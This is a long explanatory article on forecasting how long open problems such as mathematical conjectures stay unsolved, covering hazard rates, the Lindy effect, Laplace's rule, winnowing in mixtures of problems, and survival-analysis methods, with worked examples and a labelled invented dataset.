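# Do problems that have stayed open longer take longer to solve? Tests on mathematical conjectures and technologies, and what they imply for AGI

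## What does an elapsed-time prior predict, and what would count as a test of it?

An elapsed-time prior is a forecast of when something will happen, based only on how long it has gone without happening. Forecasters use such priors when they have little else to go on, as with open problems in mathematics or with artificial general intelligence (AGI), software that could do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human. For example, if a conjecture has been open for 50 years, how likely is it to be solved in the next ten? One common answer is that the 50 years are irrelevant, because the chance of a solution next year is the same as it was last year. Another is that a problem open for that long will probably stay open for a long time yet, and that one open for 200 years will take longer still. These answers give different probabilities, and in principle a list of old problems could show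 which is more accurate. But both answers would pass the best-known check of the second kind of reasoning.

### Hazard rates and memory

The *resolution time* of a problem is the number of years from its posing to its solution, where disproving a conjecture counts as solving it. For a large collection of problems, each followed from the day it was posed, the *survival function*, S(t), is the share still open at age t. The *hazard rate* is the chance per year that a problem is solved, given that it is still open. If 80 problems out of 100 are still open at age 50, and mathematicians solve 4 of them in the following year, the hazard rate at that age is 4 in 80, or 5%, rather than 4 in 100, because the 20 problems already solved are not counted.

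The survival curve and the hazard curve each determine the other. As the philosopher Toby Ord (2023) explains in *The Lindy Effect*, survival decays exponentially in the area under the hazard curve. If the hazard rate is a constant h, the area up to age t is h × t, so S(t) = e^(−ht).

If a problem has already been open for n years, the chance that it stays open for m more is S(n+m) / S(n) = e^(−h(n+m)) / e^(−hn) = e^(−hm), which does not depend on n. Statisticians call such a process *memoryless*. With a hazard rate of 0.01 per year, the chance of a solution within ten years is 1 − e^(−0.1), or 9.5%, and the average remaining wait is 100 years, whether the problem is new or two centuries old. Radioactive atoms behave the same way. In *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, the physicist Carlton Caves (2000) gives the example of an excited atom with an average life of 20 minutes. If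 it has not decayed 15 minutes after excitation, its expected remaining life is still 20 minutes.

### The Lindy effect, broad and narrow

The rival view is named after Lindy's deli, the setting of an anecdote about how long comedians' careers last. Ord recounts that Albert Goldman published the anecdote in 1964, that Benoît Mandelbrot first stated the idea clearly in 1982 and called it "Lindy's Law", and that Nassim Taleb later applied it to books, so a book that has been in print for forty years can expect forty more. For an open problem, the same reasoning predicts that the longer it has been open, the longer it will probably stay open.

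In its broad form, the Lindy effect means that expected remaining time grows with elapsed time. This happens whenever the hazard rate falls steadily with age. If the hazard rate is constant, expected remaining time stays the same. The broad form doesn't specify how fast expected remaining time grows, so a hazard rate that fell from 1.0% to 0.9% over two centuries would satisfy it but would hardly matter to a forecaster.

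The narrow form makes a much stronger claim, that the remaining time equals the present age. "Remaining time" here usually means either the mean or the median, and the two require different curves. Both curves belong to the Pareto family, in which a problem that has reached age t₀ stays open past age t with probability (t₀/t)^α. The larger the exponent α, the faster this probability falls as t grows.

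- For the mean, the average total life of a problem that has reached t₀ works out at αt₀/(α−1), so the average time remaining is t₀/(α−1). This equals t₀ when α = 2.
- For the median, half the problems must still be open at age 2t₀. That requires (1/2)^α = 1/2, so α = 1.

No single exponent makes both the mean and the median remaining time equal to a problem's age. Suppose α = 2 and the conjecture is 50 years old. Its mean remaining time is 50 years, but half of all such conjectures are solved by age 71 (50 times the square root of 2), so the median wait is only about 21 years. The mean is higher because a minority of problems last much longer. With α = 1, the median wait is 50 years, but the tail is so thick that the mean is infinite. Someone who expects a problem to last "as long again" therefore has to specify which version they intend. The choice matters because the hazard rate of a Pareto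 curve is α/t, so the mean version implies twice the hazard of the median version at every age.

Ord finds the median version more natural, partly because a calculation with quite different starting assumptions also produces it. He also warns that an infinite mean depends entirely on durations far longer than any observed, which makes medians safer to work with.

### Laplace's rule

That calculation is Laplace's rule of succession. It treats each year as a draw, with replacement, from an urn in which drawing a black ball means that somebody solves the problem. The share of black balls, p, is fixed but unknown. Laplace assumed that, before any draws, every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely.

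After n draws without a black ball, high values of p look less plausible, because a high p would probably have produced a success by now. The probability of n failures in a row is (1−p)^n, so the forecaster weights each value of p by that amount. The weighted average of p is the integral of p(1−p)^n, which is 1/((n+1)(n+2)), divided by the integral of (1−p)^n, which is 1/(n+1). This gives Laplace's rule that after n failures, the chance of success on the next draw is 1/(n+2).

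For a forecast over several years, it is a mistake to multiply 1/(n+2) by the number of years, since each further failure lowers the next year's chance. The chance of failing again next year is (n+1)/(n+2), then (n+2)/(n+3) the year after, and so on. In the product nearly everything cancels, leaving (n+1)/(n+m+1) as the chance that the problem is still open after m more years. Zabell (1989), in *The Rule of Succession*, derives the same expression for a run of n that continues to a total length N, namely (n+1)/(N+1). The chance of a solution within m further years is whatever is left over:

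**m / (n + m + 1)**

We can derive this result without integrals by extending a picture in *Laplace's Rule of Succession*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong. Suppose we roll one ball onto a billiard table and mark where it stops. We then roll another ball for each year, and count a success if it stops to the left of the mark. The first n years are all failures exactly when the marked ball is the leftmost of n+1. Any ball is equally likely to be the leftmost, so the probability of this is 1/(n+1). Likewise, the probability of n+m failures in a row is 1/(n+m+1). Dividing the second probability by the first gives the formula above.

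Laplace's own example has often been ridiculed. He counted 1,826,213 days in five thousand years of recorded history, with a sunrise on every one, and put the odds of another at 1,826,214 to 1. For open problems, the rule is weakest when there have been few trials. Before the first trial, n is 0 and the rule gives a 50% chance of success in the first year, which is far too high for a hard conjecture. This starting point matters less as the years of failure accumulate, but its influence never quite disappears. The formula also tends to 1 as m grows, so anyone who applies it assumes that every problem will eventually be solved.

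Laplace's rule doesn't specify how long a trial lasts, and *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) shows that the choice changes the answer. In its example, a region has gone a decade without an earthquake. The chance of another quiet decade is 2/3 if the decade counts as one trial, but 11/21, or about 52%, if it counts as ten yearly trials. As the trials get shorter, the chance approaches one half. In general, after T years without success, the chance of t more years without one approaches T/(T+t), which is the Pareto curve with exponent 1. The median Lindy rule is therefore the limit of Laplace's rule as trials get shorter, and it doesn't depend on the unit of time.

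### The conjecture at 50 and at 200

Here are the answers to the opening question, with two other ages for comparison. Each figure is the chance of a solution within the next ten years.

| Rule | Open 50 years | Open 100 years | Open 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard rate of 0.01 | 9.5% | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| Laplace's rule, yearly trials | 16.4% | 9.0% | 4.7% |
| Lindy, median version (α = 1) | 16.7% | 9.1% | 4.8% |
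| Lindy, mean version (α = 2) | 30.6% | 17.4% | 9.3% |

Laplace's rule and the median Lindy rule give almost the same predictions at these ages. The constant hazard rate nearly matches both of them at age 100, and nearly matches the mean version of Lindy at age 200. Finding that 9% of century-old conjectures were solved in the next decade would therefore not show which view is right. A test has to compare conjectures of different ages. Under Laplace's rule, the 50-year-old conjecture is about three and a half times as likely to be solved in the next decade as the 200-year-old one, while under any constant hazard rate they are equally likely to be solved.

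The rows also differ in what a forecaster needs to know. The figure of 0.01 has to be estimated, presumably from a record of similar problems, whereas the Lindy rows require only the age. That is their whole appeal, but Caves thinks it also limits them. He reports that even J. Richard Gott, the Princeton astrophysicist who did most to popularise forecasts from age alone, concedes that his method does not apply to an exponential decay whose rate is known.

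### Two kinds of Lindy effect

Laplace's urn yields a Lindy rule even though the share of black balls never changes, because the forecaster's estimate of that share does. Ord distinguishes two kinds of Lindy effect, and the difference matters for testing. An *empirical* Lindy effect is a pattern in observed lifespans, in which old problems are solved at a lower rate than young ones. Anyone with enough dated records can look for it, and might not find it. An *epistemic* Lindy effect is a pattern in a forecaster's estimates, in which the expected remaining wait grows as time passes because the forecaster began unsure of the hazard rate. Ord does not think an experiment could refute this second effect; one can only ask which starting assumptions produce it and whether they were sensible.

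A forecaster's falling estimate for one problem and a falling hazard rate across a class of problems are easy to confuse, because the mathematics is the same. They coincide if the forecaster knows the true distribution of resolution times for certain, but otherwise they can differ. The hazard rate can fall across a collection that mixes easy and hard problems without any one problem getting harder. A forecaster may also be reasonable in applying Laplace's rule to a single conjecture even though conjectures as a class turn out to have a constant hazard rate. It would be unreasonable, however, to keep applying the rule unchanged once the class data are in.

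### Why good calibration proves so little

Suppose a forecaster always guesses that the remaining time equals the present age. Ord shows that this guess will be too high and too low equally often, whatever the true distribution is. Take a conjecture that mathematicians solve at age 80, and suppose the forecaster guesses once a year until then. At age 30 the guess is 30 more years and the truth is 50, so the guess is too low, as is every guess before age 40. Every guess after age 40 is too high. Half the errors go each way, and the same is true for a conjecture solved at any other age, so it is also true for any collection of conjectures. It even holds for human lifespans, where hazard rates climb steeply in old age and the Lindy effect is plainly false. The guesses there are still very inaccurate, since the forecaster gives a newborn no time at all and a 90-year-old another 90 years.

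A Lindy forecaster can look perfectly calibrated even when there is no empirical Lindy effect, because errors at different ages can cancel out. If people pose new problems at a steady pace and every problem has a constant hazard rate of 0.01 per year, we can survey all the problems open on a given date. The Lindy guess is that each will stay open for as long again as it already has. That guess is too low for 90% of the ten-year-old problems, 61% of the 50-year-old ones and only 14% of the 200-year-old ones. Across all ages, it is too low for exactly 50%.

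Gott's well-known check has this problem. Gott argued that an observer who arrives at no special moment has a 95% chance of landing in the middle 95% of a thing's life, and inferred that its future will last between 1/39 and 39 times its past. *How to Predict Everything* (Ferris, 1999) describes how, on 27 May 1993, he looked up the 44 Broadway and off-Broadway shows listed in *The New Yorker*, telephoned each theatre to learn when its show had opened, and computed an interval for each closing date. By the summer of 1999, 36 had closed, all within their intervals. By 2016, according to Ord, 42 had closed, still all within their intervals.

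The intervals were very wide, running from about nine days to 39 years for a show that had been open for a year. A deeper difficulty is that, as Caves proved, such intervals have their advertised coverage for any distribution of lifespans, provided the sample is taken without regard to age and starting dates are spread evenly over time. The shows would therefore have passed the test whether their hazard rate was constant or rose with age, as it does for cars. The economist John Quiggin (2007), in *Towards a survival analysis for the Copernicans*, complained that the Broadway data called for ordinary survival analysis, which fits a curve to observed durations. He acknowledged that this is technically fiddly and needs some assumption about how many shows open each year, but said it raises no deep logical puzzle.

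Caves challenged Gott to bet on the lifespans of dogs. His 2008 sequel, also titled *Predicting future duration from present age*, recounts that in December 1999 he compiled a notarised list of 24 dogs belonging to members of his department. Gott's rule gives each dog an even chance of reaching twice its current age. Caves picked the six dogs that were over ten years old and offered to bet $1,000 on each that it would not reach twice its age, at two-to-one odds in Gott's favour. Gott declined. Physics World reported that he considered the bet biased against his theory and held that his rule covered only a dog drawn at random from the whole list. All six dogs had died by the middle of 2008, before any had doubled its age. If the even chances had been right, that would happen once in 64 tries. Gott's defence is correct, but it means his rule can't be used to forecast how long a particular dog,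 or conjecture, of known age will last, which is the forecast anyone would want.

### Comparing rates at different ages

A real test, then, has to split the sample by age and compare the rates at which things end. *Weibull in the West End* did this for London theatre in 1975, nearly two decades before Gott's paper. Commander Hill, a British naval officer, wanted lively data for teaching engineers about equipment failure. He analysed shows from 1950 to 1970 that had run for at least 250 performances. He excluded those at the London Palladium, whose management seemed to replace shows on a schedule, which left 293 shows, ten of them still running. He then fitted a Weibull curve, a standard form whose *shape* parameter is below 1 when the hazard rate falls with age, 1 when it is constant, and above 1 when it rises.

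Between 250 and 1,000 performances the shape parameter was 0.86, so the hazard, or the chance of closing at each performance, fell gently. Past 1,000 the shape parameter was 1, which means the hazard was constant. Hill's fitted curves imply that the hazard averaged about 0.3% in the earlier stretch and 0.12% in the later one. So a show that had reached 1,000 performances was safer than one at 300, but a show at 3,000 was no safer than one at 1,000. The median Lindy rule would put the chance of a further 850 performances at 54% for a show at 1,000 and 78% for a show at 3,000, while the fitted curve gives 37% for both. The flat stretch is open to dispute, because few shows ran that long and Hill drew the line by eye. Still, Gott's tally could not have provided this kind of evidence, however many shows it included.

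Other age-by-age comparisons have given different results, which is some reason not to expect one law for everything. *The mortality of companies* (Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues, 2015) followed more than 25,000 publicly traded North American companies from 1950 to 2009 and found a roughly constant hazard rate, with a half-life of about a decade regardless of age. Compared with a constant rate, it found fewer deaths in the first few years and hints of more very long-lived firms. *Modelling the longevity of complex living systems* (2024) found a similar pattern in the extinction of even-toed hoofed mammal species, using a test that anyone can do by eye. If survivors are plotted on a logarithmic scale against ordinary time, a constant hazard gives a straight line, whereas a power law gives a straight line only when both scales are logarithmic.

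*Not All Memories Age the Same* (2026) finds a Lindy pattern in knowledge graphs, which are databases that store facts as links between things. Newer facts were less likely to supersede older entries. The best-fitting curve was a log-normal rather than a Weibull. A log-normal's hazard rate rises to a peak and then declines, but most of the observed range was past the peak.

Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2006), in *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition*, used real distributions of several everyday quantities to work out the best guess of each final total from the amount so far. Film takings roughly follow a power law, so the best guess multiplies the takings so far by a constant: a film that has made $40 million will probably end near $60 million. For the terms of US representatives, the best guess adds a fixed number of years to the time already served, as it would for a memoryless process.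 The film rule doesn't work for human lifespans, because it would predict that a ten-year-old girl will die at 15 and her 75-year-old grandfather at 112.

The mathematics alone doesn't determine which of these a conjecture resembles. To find out, one would take problems of different ages that were open on the same date and count how many of each age are solved over the same period. With 100 conjectures aged 50 and 100 aged 200, a constant hazard rate of any size predicts about equal numbers of solutions in the next decade, while the median Lindy rule predicts about 17 against 5. Chance would typically shift the gap by about four, so a difference of 12 should be detectable. With 20 conjectures in each group, the Lindy prediction shrinks to about 3 against 1, a gap that chance could easily produce or wipe out.

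## Why can the expected wait grow when no single problem gets harder?

Old problems on a list can be solved at a lower rate than young ones even if problems don't get harder with age and mathematicians don't give up on them. When a list mixes easy and hard problems, mathematicians tend to solve the easy ones first, so the problems still open after a century are mostly those that were hard from the start. The hazard rate for the whole list therefore falls, even though the chance of solving any particular problem never changes. Ord calls this winnowing.

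### A list with two types of problem

Suppose mathematicians pose 1,000 conjectures in the same year. Half are easy, with a constant hazard rate of 0.05 per year, and half are hard, with a constant hazard rate of 0.005. The average remaining wait is always 20 years for an easy conjecture and 200 years for a hard one.

| Age | Easy ones still open | Hard ones still open | Average hazard rate | Mean remaining wait |
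|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 500 | 2.75% | 110 years |
| 50 | 41 | 389 | 0.93% | 183 years |
| 100 | 3 | 303 | 0.55% | 198 years |
| 200 | 0 | 184 | 0.50% | 200 years |

The average hazard rate is 0.05 times the easy share of the open problems plus 0.005 times the hard share. As the easy share shrinks from 50% to about 1% over the first century, the average falls by four-fifths and the expected wait nearly doubles. After that, the average hazard rate is almost constant.

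A test on such a list could therefore support the Lindy view or fail to, depending on the ages it compared. Mathematicians would solve about 22% of the new problems within ten years but only 8% of those aged 50, which looks like strong support. For problems aged 100 and 200, the figures are 5.3% and 4.9%, and only a test on a very long list would detect the difference.

The average falls faster when the open problems differ more, because its rate of decline equals the variance of their hazard rates. At the start, the two rates in the example are each 0.0225 from the average, so the variance is about 0.0005 and the average drops from 2.75% to roughly 2.70% in the first year. Since a variance can't be negative, the average of a mixture of constant hazard rates can never rise.

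*Heterogeneity's Ruses* (Vaupel and Yashin, 1985) applies the two-type model to released prisoners. The rate of reoffending falls with time since release, but this could happen even if no prisoner's own risk declined, because those at high risk reoffend early and drop out of the count. The paper's example of oil exploration is closer to mathematics. Over a century, finding a given amount of oil took more and more drilling, even though geologists had probably become more skilled, because earlier geologists had already found the biggest and most accessible fields.

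### Proschan's air conditioners

The standard source for this result is Frank Proschan's 1963 paper, *Theoretical Explanation of Observed Decreasing Failure Rate*. Proschan had records of how long the air-conditioning units on Boeing 720 airliners ran between failures. When he pooled the intervals from different planes, the hazard rate fell, meaning that the longer a unit had run since its last repair, the less likely it was to fail in the next hour. His explanation was that each unit had a constant failure rate but the rates differed between planes, so the long intervals came mostly from the better units. The pooled rate could therefore fall without any unit improving with use. Proschan showed that pooling exponential distributions with different rates always produces a falling hazard rate.

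A mixture of different constant rates also makes a plot of survivors on a logarithmic scale curve upwards instead of running straight. *Christmas, the perfect time to read up on the failure statistics* (2013), a University of Surrey physics blog post about Proschan's paper, proposes using this on small droplets that crystallise at random times. Droplets that look identical may differ because some contain an invisible speck of dirt that speeds up crystallisation.

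Later analyses mostly support Proschan. Lindqvist (2006), in *On the Statistical Modeling and Analysis of Repairable Systems*, refitted the data and found that the intervals for each plane were close to exponential, while the failure rates of different planes typically differed from the average by about a third. Failures also became slightly more frequent as the planes accumulated operating time (p = 0.022). Under the fitted curve, doubling the operating time raised a unit's failure rate by about 12%. The pooled hazard rate was falling even though the units were, if anything, slowly wearing out.

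The trend differed between planes. *Finite-horizon maintenance under geometric-process models* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that failures of plane 7912 came closer together over time, while those of plane 7913 grew further apart. Lindqvist's plot for plane 7913 shows no clear departure from a steady failure rate, so that plane's trend is probably weak. Sorting still accounts for most of the pattern Proschan set out to explain.

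### The gamma mixture

Real problems do not come in two types, and a more useful model lets their hazard rates vary continuously. The usual choice is a gamma distribution, in which the density of problems with hazard rate k is proportional to k^(α−1) e^(−βk). A problem with hazard rate k is still open at age t with probability e^(−kt). Multiplying the density by this probability simply replaces β with β + t, so the hazard rates of the surviving problems also follow a gamma distribution. Integrating over k gives the survival function for the whole list:

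**S(t) = (β / (β + t))^α**

The other quantities follow from it:

- The average hazard rate at age t is α / (β + t).
- The median remaining time is (β + t)(2^(1/α) − 1).
- The mean remaining time is (β + t) / (α − 1) if α is greater than 1, and infinite otherwise.

The parameter α describes how similar the problems are. The standard deviation of their hazard rates is the mean divided by the square root of α, so a small α means the rates vary widely. Lindqvist's estimate for the air conditioners corresponds to an α of about 9. The average hazard rate of the problems still open starts at α/β and halves after β years.

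The halving is easier to notice when α is small, because the share of problems still open at age β is 2^(−α). Half remain if α is 1, but only one in 512 remains if α is 9, and a constant hazard rate would then fit most of the record quite well.

As Nicholas Dorsch (2026), in a blog post also titled *The Lindy Effect*, points out, surviving to age t simply adds t to β. One can therefore think of β as years of failure already on the books when the problem is posed, and the actual years of failure make little difference until they are comparable with it. With α = 2 and β = 100, the first decade hardly changes the forecast:

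| Age | Average hazard rate | Median remaining time | Mean remaining time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | 41 years | 100 years |
| 10 | 1.8% | 46 years | 110 years |
| 100 | 1.0% | 83 years | 200 years |
| 1,000 | 0.18% | 456 years | 1,100 years |

With α = 2 the mean remaining time is β + t, and with α = 1 the median remaining time is β + t. When t is much larger than β, both are close to the problem's age, which gives the narrow Lindy rules. Laplace's rule with yearly trials gives exactly the same survival shares as a gamma mixture with α = 1 and β = 1 year, which is why the rule is so overconfident about new problems. Tom Davidson's prior for AGI is also a gamma mixture, with β chosen for a harder goal.

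### Ord's derivation, and hazards that rise

Ord reaches a Lindy effect from a different starting point. He assumes that the hazard rate k is constant but could be anything between 0 and some maximum K, with every value equally likely. Averaging e^(−kt) over that range gives

**S(t) = (1 − e^(−Kt)) / (Kt)**

Once Kt is large, the exponential term is tiny and S(t) is close to 1/(Kt). This is the Pareto curve with exponent 1, the median version of Lindy. The average hazard rate starts at K/2 and approaches 1/t. If K is 0.1, the rate starts at 5% and falls to 1.9% at age 50 and 1.0% at age 100, by which point the forecast barely depends on K.

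The exponent depends on how common very small hazard rates are, since only problems with such rates stay open for long. A uniform distribution and a gamma distribution with α = 1 both have a positive density at zero, and both eventually give an exponent of 1. If the gamma distribution has α = 2, its density falls to zero as the hazard rate does, so near-impossible problems are rarer and the exponent is 2.

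Ord then lets every problem get easier with age. Suppose each hazard rate grows as a power of age, k × t^b, with k again uniform between 0 and K. The area under the hazard curve up to age t is k × t^(b+1) / (b+1), and the same averaging gives a survival function that approaches (b+1) / (K × t^(b+1)), a Pareto curve with exponent b + 1. With b = 1, each problem's hazard rate doubles between age 50 and age 100. Yet the average hazard rate across the problems still open approaches 2/t, which falls with age, and their mean remaining wait approaches their age. This happens because easier problems tend to be solved first, and this sorting more than offsets the improvement in each problem.

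The engineering literature contains similar reversals. Gurland and Sethuraman (1994), in *How Pooling Failure Data May Reverse Increasing Failure Rates*, describe a pool where 70% of units have a hazard rate that rises with the square root of age and 30% have a low constant rate. The pool's overall hazard rate starts to fall when about half of the units with rising rates are still running.

### Where the effect stops

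The first of two limits Ord finds is a floor on the hazard rate. If every problem has at least a chance ε of being solved each year, the list eventually behaves as if the hazard rate were constant at ε. For rates spread uniformly above the floor, the average at a high age t is close to ε + 1/t. With ε = 0.005, this is 2.5% at age 50 but 1.0% at age 200, and the expected wait can never exceed 200 years. The two-type list has such a floor, which is why its average hazard rate flattens out. A list with even a few unsolvable problems has no floor, and its average hazard rate keeps falling towards zero.

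The second limit is exponential growth. If each hazard rate grows as e^(ct), Ord's survival curve has an exponential tail and the Lindy effect disappears. He suggests this is why human lifespans don't show the effect, since the risk of death rises exponentially in later life. Sorting continues in this case, but it can only hold the average hazard rate steady at about c.

However, Gurland and Sethuraman show that the pooled rate can fall even when gamma-distributed hazard rates all grow exponentially, provided the rates start high enough. Suppose that α is 1, the average hazard rate starts at 3%, and every problem's own rate grows by 1% per year. Their formula puts the pooled rate at about 1.7% at age 50 and 1.3% at age 100, when it is still falling toward 1%. By then, each surviving problem's own rate is 2.7 times what it was at the start, yet a historian with a century of records would see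 a clear Lindy pattern.

### Sorting or a real change in difficulty?

The chance of solving a particular problem falls if researchers lose interest and rises if partial results accumulate or someone invents a better tool. Ord also discusses Taleb's suggestion that a thing's robustness drifts up and down at random, and that its life ends when its robustness first hits a minimum. For a conjecture, this would mean that the distance to a proof shrinks and grows unpredictably. This model leads to a Pareto curve with exponent 1/2, for which the median remaining time is three times the age, even though problems have no tendency to get harder.

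Solution dates alone aren't enough to distinguish all these explanations. Suppose identical problems all lost researchers' attention over time, so that each one's hazard fell as α/(β + t). Their survival curve would be exactly that of the gamma mixture, in which each problem's hazard stays constant. Ord notes that one could tell the difference by inspecting each object's hazard rate directly or by repeating the experiment on a single object. Proschan could repeat the experiment because each air conditioner failed many times, but a conjecture is solved only once. Lindqvist explains that when each unit has only one event, individual differences in hazard can't be identified unless several units share the same underlying rate, as members of a family might.

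Problems from the same subfield or the same author's list might serve as such families. If mathematicians consistently solve some families faster than others, some sorting must be happening. Experts could also rate the difficulty of problems when they are posed, before anyone knows which will last. Perfect ratings would split the two-type list into two groups with flat hazard rates of 5% and 0.5%. With real ratings, the hazard rate would probably still decline somewhat within each group, possibly because of differences the experts missed. Ratings can therefore show that sorting explains most of a decline more easily than they can show that it doesn't.

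Loss of interest should be visible in records of effort. If solutions per calendar year fall as problems age but solutions per researcher-year stay level, the likely cause is that fewer people are working on old problems. Under pure sorting, both rates fall. The two explanations can be hard to tell apart, though, because researchers may leave a problem after learning how hard it is.

A rise in the hazard rate is more informative than a fall, because sorting among constant rates can't produce a rise. If conjectures are solved at a higher rate in their second decade than in their first, something about the problems or the people working on them must have changed. The log-normal curve for superseded facts in knowledge graphs has an early rise of this kind.

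New tools affect the average differently, because they reach problems of every age on the same date. If a technique doubled every hazard rate on the two-type list when the problems were 50 years old, the average would rise from 0.93% to 1.86%. If the technique had been available from the start, the average at age 50 would be 1.10%, only 18% above the original figure, because mathematicians would already have used it to solve most of the easy problems. Vaupel and Yashin describe the reverse in medicine, where saving frail children can raise the death rate in old age without making any old person less healthy. A survey of old problems taken long after a tool appeared could therefore badly understate how much the tool helped.

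### Forecasting a single problem

The same arithmetic applies to a single conjecture. Suppose it comes from the two-type list, and a forecaster who doesn't know its type starts with even odds that it is easy or hard. An easy conjecture has an 8.2% chance of staying open for 50 years and a hard one has a 77.9% chance, so after 50 years of failure the probability that this one is easy is 8.2/(8.2 + 77.9), or about 9.5%. The forecast for the next year drops from 2.75% to 0.93%, and the expected wait rises from 110 years to 183. Ord points out that the change is in the observer, since the conjecture's true hazard rate stayed at either 5% or 0.5% throughout.

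If an expert could show at the outset that the conjecture was hard, the expected wait would stay at 200 years however long the conjecture remained open. With only partial knowledge of its difficulty, a forecaster would still update as time passed, but by less than one who knew nothing. Suppose two forecasters both start with an average hazard rate of 1% a year for the same conjecture. One knows very little and uses α = 1 and β = 100. The other has extensive records of similar problems, finds that their hazard rates differ little, and uses α = 50 and β = 5,000. After a century without a solution, the first forecaster's estimate for the next year has halved to 0.5%, while the second's has fallen only to 0.98%.

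## How is a hazard rate estimated from a list of solved and unsolved problems?

The forecaster whose estimate barely changed after a century of failure had extensive records of similar problems. Such records usually list the year each problem was posed and, for the solved ones, the year of the solution. Cancer researchers have the same kind of data, because some patients are still alive when a trial ends, and the researchers' methods also work for conjectures.

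### Ten invented problems

Suppose a historian draws up this list in 2020.

| Problem | Posed | Solved | Years open |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1908 | 1920 | 12 |
| B | 1960 | 1985 | 25 |
| C | 1990 | – | 30+ |
| D | 1930 | 1970 | 40 |
| E | 1965 | – | 55+ |
| F | 1910 | 1980 | 70 |
| G | 1940 | – | 80+ |
| H | 1890 | 1995 | 105 |
| I | 1900 | – | 120+ |
| J | 1860 | – | 160+ |

A plus sign marks a problem that is still open. Its resolution time is *censored*, meaning the historian knows only that it exceeds the figure shown.

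*Survival Analysis Part I* (Clark, Bradburn and colleagues, 2003), a primer for cancer researchers, describes the Kaplan–Meier method, the standard way to estimate a survival function from such data. The method is to calculate, at each age when a problem was solved, what share of the problems open just before then stayed open, and to multiply these shares together. This works because the chance that a problem stays open past age 40 is the chance that it stays open past 25, multiplied by the chance that a problem still open after 25 stays open past 40. The estimated survival curve drops only at ages when a problem was solved.

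| Age | Open just before | Share that stayed open | Survival estimate S | −ln S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 10 | 9/10 | 0.900 | 0.105 |
| 25 | 9 | 8/9 | 0.800 | 0.223 |
| 40 | 7 | 6/7 | 0.686 | 0.377 |
| 70 | 5 | 4/5 | 0.549 | 0.600 |
| 105 | 3 | 2/3 | 0.366 | 1.006 |

The count falls from 9 to 7 between ages 25 and 40 because someone solved problem B and because problem C is only 30 years old. C still counts at ages 12 and 25 because it was open then. The estimated median resolution time is 105 years, the age at which the curve first drops below one half.

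The last column is the area under the hazard curve up to that point, and its slope is the hazard rate. The hazard rate is also how steeply S falls when plotted on a logarithmic scale. The column rises by 0.377 over the first 40 years, or 0.94% per year, and by 0.629 over the next 65, or 0.97% per year, so the hazard rate looks almost constant.

Both slopes are a little too steep, because each stretch ends just after a solution and leaves out the years without a solution that followed. On a short list, dividing the number of solutions by the total years the problems were open is safer. The ten problems have been open for a combined 697 years, so five solutions give a rate of 0.72% per year, or a mean resolution time of 139 years if the hazard rate is constant. The rate is 0.74% before age 50 (3 solutions in 407 problem-years) and 0.69% afterwards (2 in 290).

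These estimates are very uncertain because they are based on only five solutions. A 95% interval for the mean resolution time runs from roughly 70 to 430 years. The last survival estimate, 37%, has a standard error of 19 percentage points. Clark and colleagues suggest cutting survival curves off before the end of the record, because few cases remain there.

### Leaving out the open problems

If the historian kept only the five solved problems, the mean resolution time would be 50 years instead of 139, and the median would be 40 instead of 105. *Statistical Methods in Survival Analysis*, a textbook chapter, describes the same mistake in tests of machine parts. The parts still running at the end of a test are typically the best ones, so an engineer who discards them underestimates how long parts last. Waiting for every part to fail would give a valid estimate but is impractical, and some conjectures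 may never be solved.

Leaving out the open problems also makes the hazard rate appear to rise with age. Every problem on the shortened list was solved by 2020, so any that were already old had to be solved in the little time left before then. The measured rate rises from 1.7% before age 50 to 2.7% afterwards, a rise that the full list doesn't show.

The error gets worse when people pose more problems every year. A solved problem that took 100 years must have been posed at least 100 years ago, when people were posing fewer problems. Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, show that if the rate of posing grows by a fraction a per year, the number of solved problems with resolution time τ is proportional to e^(−aτ) f(τ), where f is the true distribution. They put a at about 0.02 for conjectures. At that rate, resolution times of 100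 years are under-represented by a factor of about seven relative to very short ones, and even a thick-tailed Pareto distribution would seem to fall off exponentially. The Kaplan–Meier method avoids this because it divides the number of problems solved at each age by the number still unsolved when they reached that age.

### Testing for a decline

To test whether the hazard rate declines with age, a statistician can fit a Weibull curve, as Hill did for theatre runs. Its hazard rate is proportional to t^(k−1), where t is age and k is the shape parameter. Between ages 10 and 100, the hazard rate falls by 37% if k = 0.8 and by 68% if k = 0.5. Under a full Lindy pattern, where the hazard rate is α/t, it falls by 90%. A Weibull curve approaches that pattern only as k nears zero.

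For the ten invented problems, the best-fitting k is about 1.2, with a standard error of about 0.5, so the data are compatible with anything from a strongly falling hazard rate to a steeply rising one. A longer list reduces the error, but slowly. Makalic and Schmidt (2022), in *Minimum message length inference of the Weibull distribution*, give a formula for the information about k in a sample, which implies a standard error of about 0.78k/√d for a list of d solved problems and no open ones. In an example in Cohen (1965), *Maximum Likelihood Estimation in the Weibull Distribution*, 20 observations from a population with k = 0.5 gave an estimate of 0.506 with a standard error of 0.084, close to the 0.088 that 0.78k/√d gives.

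For the same number of solutions, the error is larger if other problems are still open. When half the problems remain open at the same cut-off age, the 0.78 rises to about 0.93, according to Makalic and Schmidt's formula for censored data.

Suppose a list has 60 solutions and no open problems. If the true k is 1, the standard error is 0.10, so an estimate would have to be below about 0.80 to reject a constant hazard at the usual 5% level. If the true k is 0.8, the test would reject a constant hazard only about half the time, or a little over a third of the time if another 60 problems were still open. An 80% chance of detecting k = 0.8 would require about 105 solutions, or about 150 if half the list were open. Cohen calculated that 50 observations from a population with a constant hazard could easily give an estimate anywhere between 0.83 and 1.25, and he thought this justified some reluctance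 to abandon the constant-hazard model on the basis of one small sample.

Strong declines in the hazard rate are much easier to detect than weak ones. With Cohen's 20 observations, the estimate is almost six standard errors below 1. A list with 60 solutions can therefore rule out anything close to a full Lindy pattern, but the hazard rate may have fallen by a third or more even if the list shows no significant decline.

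Short lists also tend to give estimates of k that are too high, which makes a declining hazard rate harder to detect. In simulations with a true k of 1, Makalic and Schmidt found that the standard estimate averaged 1.17 with 10 observations, 1.08 with 20 and 1.03 with 50. The bias is larger when many cases are censored. Statisticians have several ways to correct for it.

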